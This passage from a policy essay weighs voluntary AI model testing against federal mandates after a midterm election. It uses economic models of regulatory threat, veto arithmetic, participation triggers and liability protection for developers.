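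A mandate would also have to keep up with the technology. If Congress had written a particular jailbreak test into law in 2024, developers might still be running it after attackers had switched to other methods. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made a similar argument against a three-year bar on new state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

Congress can avoid much of this problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the test to an agency. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards that NIST would develop. NIST could then update the test without a new law, although each update might need months of public comment. Lehane similarly says of state laws that harmonising requirements "does not mean freezing" them. Voluntary standards can also become outdated, as the low-speed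 tests in the carmakers' braking pledge did.

The case for delaying binding rules is stronger where nobody yet knows what a good test looks like, as with loss of control. It is weak for incident reports, because a developer can report a break-in without an agreed way to measure a model's abilities. California is also building expertise through legislation. SB 813, enacted in September, creates a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.

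### What a company will accept to avoid a law

Economists have studied how the threat of regulation affects voluntary action. The best-known model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a polluter an agreement, and if they can't agree, the legislature may impose a mandate. The company compares the certain cost of the agreement with the uncertain cost of the mandate. A company that cares only about expected cost accepts if

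cost of voluntary measures ≤ probability of the mandate × cost of the mandate.

Suppose a mandate would cost a company $100 million. If the company thinks the mandate has a 40 percent chance of becoming law, it will accept voluntary measures costing up to $40 million. If it thinks the chance is 70 percent, it will accept measures costing up to $70 million.

Those measures may provide more protection than their cost suggests, because the first safeguards are usually the cheapest. If cost rises with the square of protection, half of the mandate's protection costs only a quarter as much:

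| Chance of the mandate | Most the company will spend | Protection this buys, as a share of the mandate's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | 32% |
| 40% | $40 million | 63% |
| 70% | $70 million | 84% |

If Congress has a 40 percent chance of passing the mandate, relying on it would give 40 percent of the mandate's protection on average. An agreement could give up to 63 percent with certainty, so both sides can gain from one. But 63 percent is the most the company would accept, and a company that bargains well might agree to little more than 40 percent.

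A voluntary agreement can sometimes achieve as much protection as the mandate. If flexibility made voluntary measures 20 percent cheaper, full protection would cost $80 million, and the company would accept it once the chance of a law reached 80 percent. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a strong enough threat of a law can lead to the ideal level of protection but doesn't guarantee it. When several companies are involved, each may hope the others will do enough to prevent a law, which makes an agreement less likely.

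The model fits AI imperfectly. A polluter can usually estimate what a mandate would cost, whereas an AI developer doesn't know what Congress would require or how long a release might take. Most voluntary agreements are also unenforceable, so the threat of regulation has to remain credible after the company signs. Segerson (2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary programmes are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

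### Whether voluntary action delays a law

Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of legislation as fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the company change it by acting first. Officials have to spend effort to get a law passed, and the effort is worth less if the company has already solved part of the problem. The most the company will then spend in total, including what it has already spent, is

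(chance of the mandate × cost of the mandate) + (chance of no mandate × cost of its early measures).

Suppose an early package costing $10 million lowers the chance of a $100 million mandate from 70 to 40 percent. The company's limit falls from $70 million to

(0.4 × $100 million) + (0.6 × $10 million) = $46 million.

The company spent $10 million early and so reduced the most that officials can get from it by $24 million. Fleckinger and Glachant find that such early action leaves society worse off when officials then negotiate an agreement, but better off when officials can only legislate, because the early measures remain if the law fails.

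OpenAI has used voluntary testing as an argument for less regulation. In March 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), it proposed that companies receive protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal institute review their models. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) also cited its commitment to CAISI when it urged California not to duplicate other governments' requirements. These efforts don't show that voluntary cooperation helps companies avoid rules, and California still enacted SB-53.

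The absence of a federal law doesn't prove that voluntary programmes prevented one. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to weak voluntary programmes because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models the chance of a law as depending on lobbying. A well-funded industry could therefore have a voluntary programme and face no mandate even if the programme didn't change any legislator's vote.

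Voluntary testing can also make a law more likely by finding problems that alarm Congress. This can happen only if Congress learns about the problems, so CAISI's failure to publish its findings makes it a more serious concern that voluntary testing will delay binding rules.

### What the election did to the threat

Forecasters disagree about how much the Democrats' victory raised the chance of a mandate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Republican senators will be more willing to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat, and that Trump might sign a bill he would once have rejected. National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility, partly because Democrats are divided over licensing, liability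 and taxes. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one to be signed within a year.

The main reason for caution is that Trump can still veto any federal AI legislation, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If every member voted and Democrats stayed united, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

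The possibility of a veto weakens the threat of a mandate. Suppose the election raised the chance that Congress passes a mandate from 30 to 70 percent, but the chance that Trump would sign it was only 20 percent. Ignoring overrides, the chance of a law would rise from 6 to 14 percent, and a company facing a $100 million mandate would accept up to $14 million in voluntary measures instead of $6 million. If the election also raised the chance of a signature to 50 percent, the chance of a law would be 35 percent and the limit $35 million. These probabilities are invented, but they show why developers will watch Trump's position at least as closely as the vote count in Congress.

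Congress could make a mandate more likely to become law by attaching it to a spending or defence bill that Trump is reluctant to veto. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so companies planning further ahead also have to consider what the next president might sign.

Developers face threats besides a new federal law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five of them to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not legally binding, but the Democrats who made it will have subpoena power from January. Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. New state mandates may be more likely than a federal one.

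### A voluntary programme with a dated review

Congress could set a fixed trial period for voluntary testing. But if the law requires only a report at the end, the threat of binding rules barely changes. A stronger version would make testing mandatory automatically on a set date unless officials certified that developers had submitted their most capable models and fixed the serious flaws.

With an automatic duty, a company that wanted to avoid the mandate would have to show results, whereas after an ordinary review, supporters of a mandate would still have to win a new vote. Officials who disliked mandates might certify poor results as adequate, so Congress would need to set published criteria and ask someone outside the Commerce Department to check the results against them.

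How long a voluntary period should last before a mandate depends on how much waiting costs. In the worked comparison, voluntary testing was the better option at a 0.5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, so waiting cost nothing. At 1 percent, the mandate was better, and a year's delay would cost society $571 million. If lessons from that year made the mandate $500 million a year cheaper, the savings would offset the cost of the delay in about 14 months. Commerce could shorten the wait by drafting its rule while the voluntary programme is running.

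An automatic duty needs a statute, and so probably Trump's signature, but congressional committees can hold a review without him. They could call the Accord's signatories to a hearing in February 2027, after the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) already predicts that lawmakers will ask about CAISI's capacity and independence.

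### Duties triggered by low participation

Another design would impose duties on the whole industry if too few developers joined. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a similar threat with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both companies at $4 a unit if they miss the target. One company's profit depends on both choices:

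| | The other company joins | The other company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| It joins | $96 | $84 |
| It stays out | $100 | $64 |

Each company profits more by staying out if the other joins, but does better by joining if the other stays out, because joining avoids the tax. So one company makes the entire cut. This meets the target, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because two small cuts cost less than one large one.

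This outcome would be worse for AI than for pollution. One factory can make up for another by cutting its own pollution further, but a developer can't make a competitor's untested model safer by testing its own more thoroughly. Suppose five developers each carry a fifth of the risk, joining costs each of them $40 million, and participation below 80 percent triggers a mandate that costs each of them $100 million. If four join, each will stay in to avoid the mandate, and the fifth, whose models may need testing most, can refuse without triggering it.

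Raising the trigger to 100 percent removes this escape, but it lets one company that refuses to join trigger the mandate for four that cooperate. Congress could instead apply the duty only to developers that stay out. Each company would be responsible for its own choice, and officials would not need to estimate anyone's share of the total risk. But a developer that refused both the programme and the duty would be breaking the law, so this design is a mandate with two ways to comply. That may be the main reason it would appeal to people who worry about reluctant developers and the administration would oppose it.

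### Legal protection for companies that join

The government can also reward participation. If a company would spend at most $14 million on voluntary measures, and protection from lawsuits is worth $30 million to it, offering that protection in return raises its limit to $44 million. Protection would therefore be most useful while a veto keeps the threat of a mandate weak.

The same protection could make a company less careful if it covered harm from any model the government had tested. CAISI can miss dangers, and people harmed by a danger it missed would lose their claims. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would also have exempted participants from state rules, which would have removed one of the threats that give companies a reason to act voluntarily.

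The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides a narrower protection, letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have extended it through fiscal 2035. Congress could protect developers the same way when they share test results or warnings about escaped agents, while leaving them fully liable for the harm their models cause.
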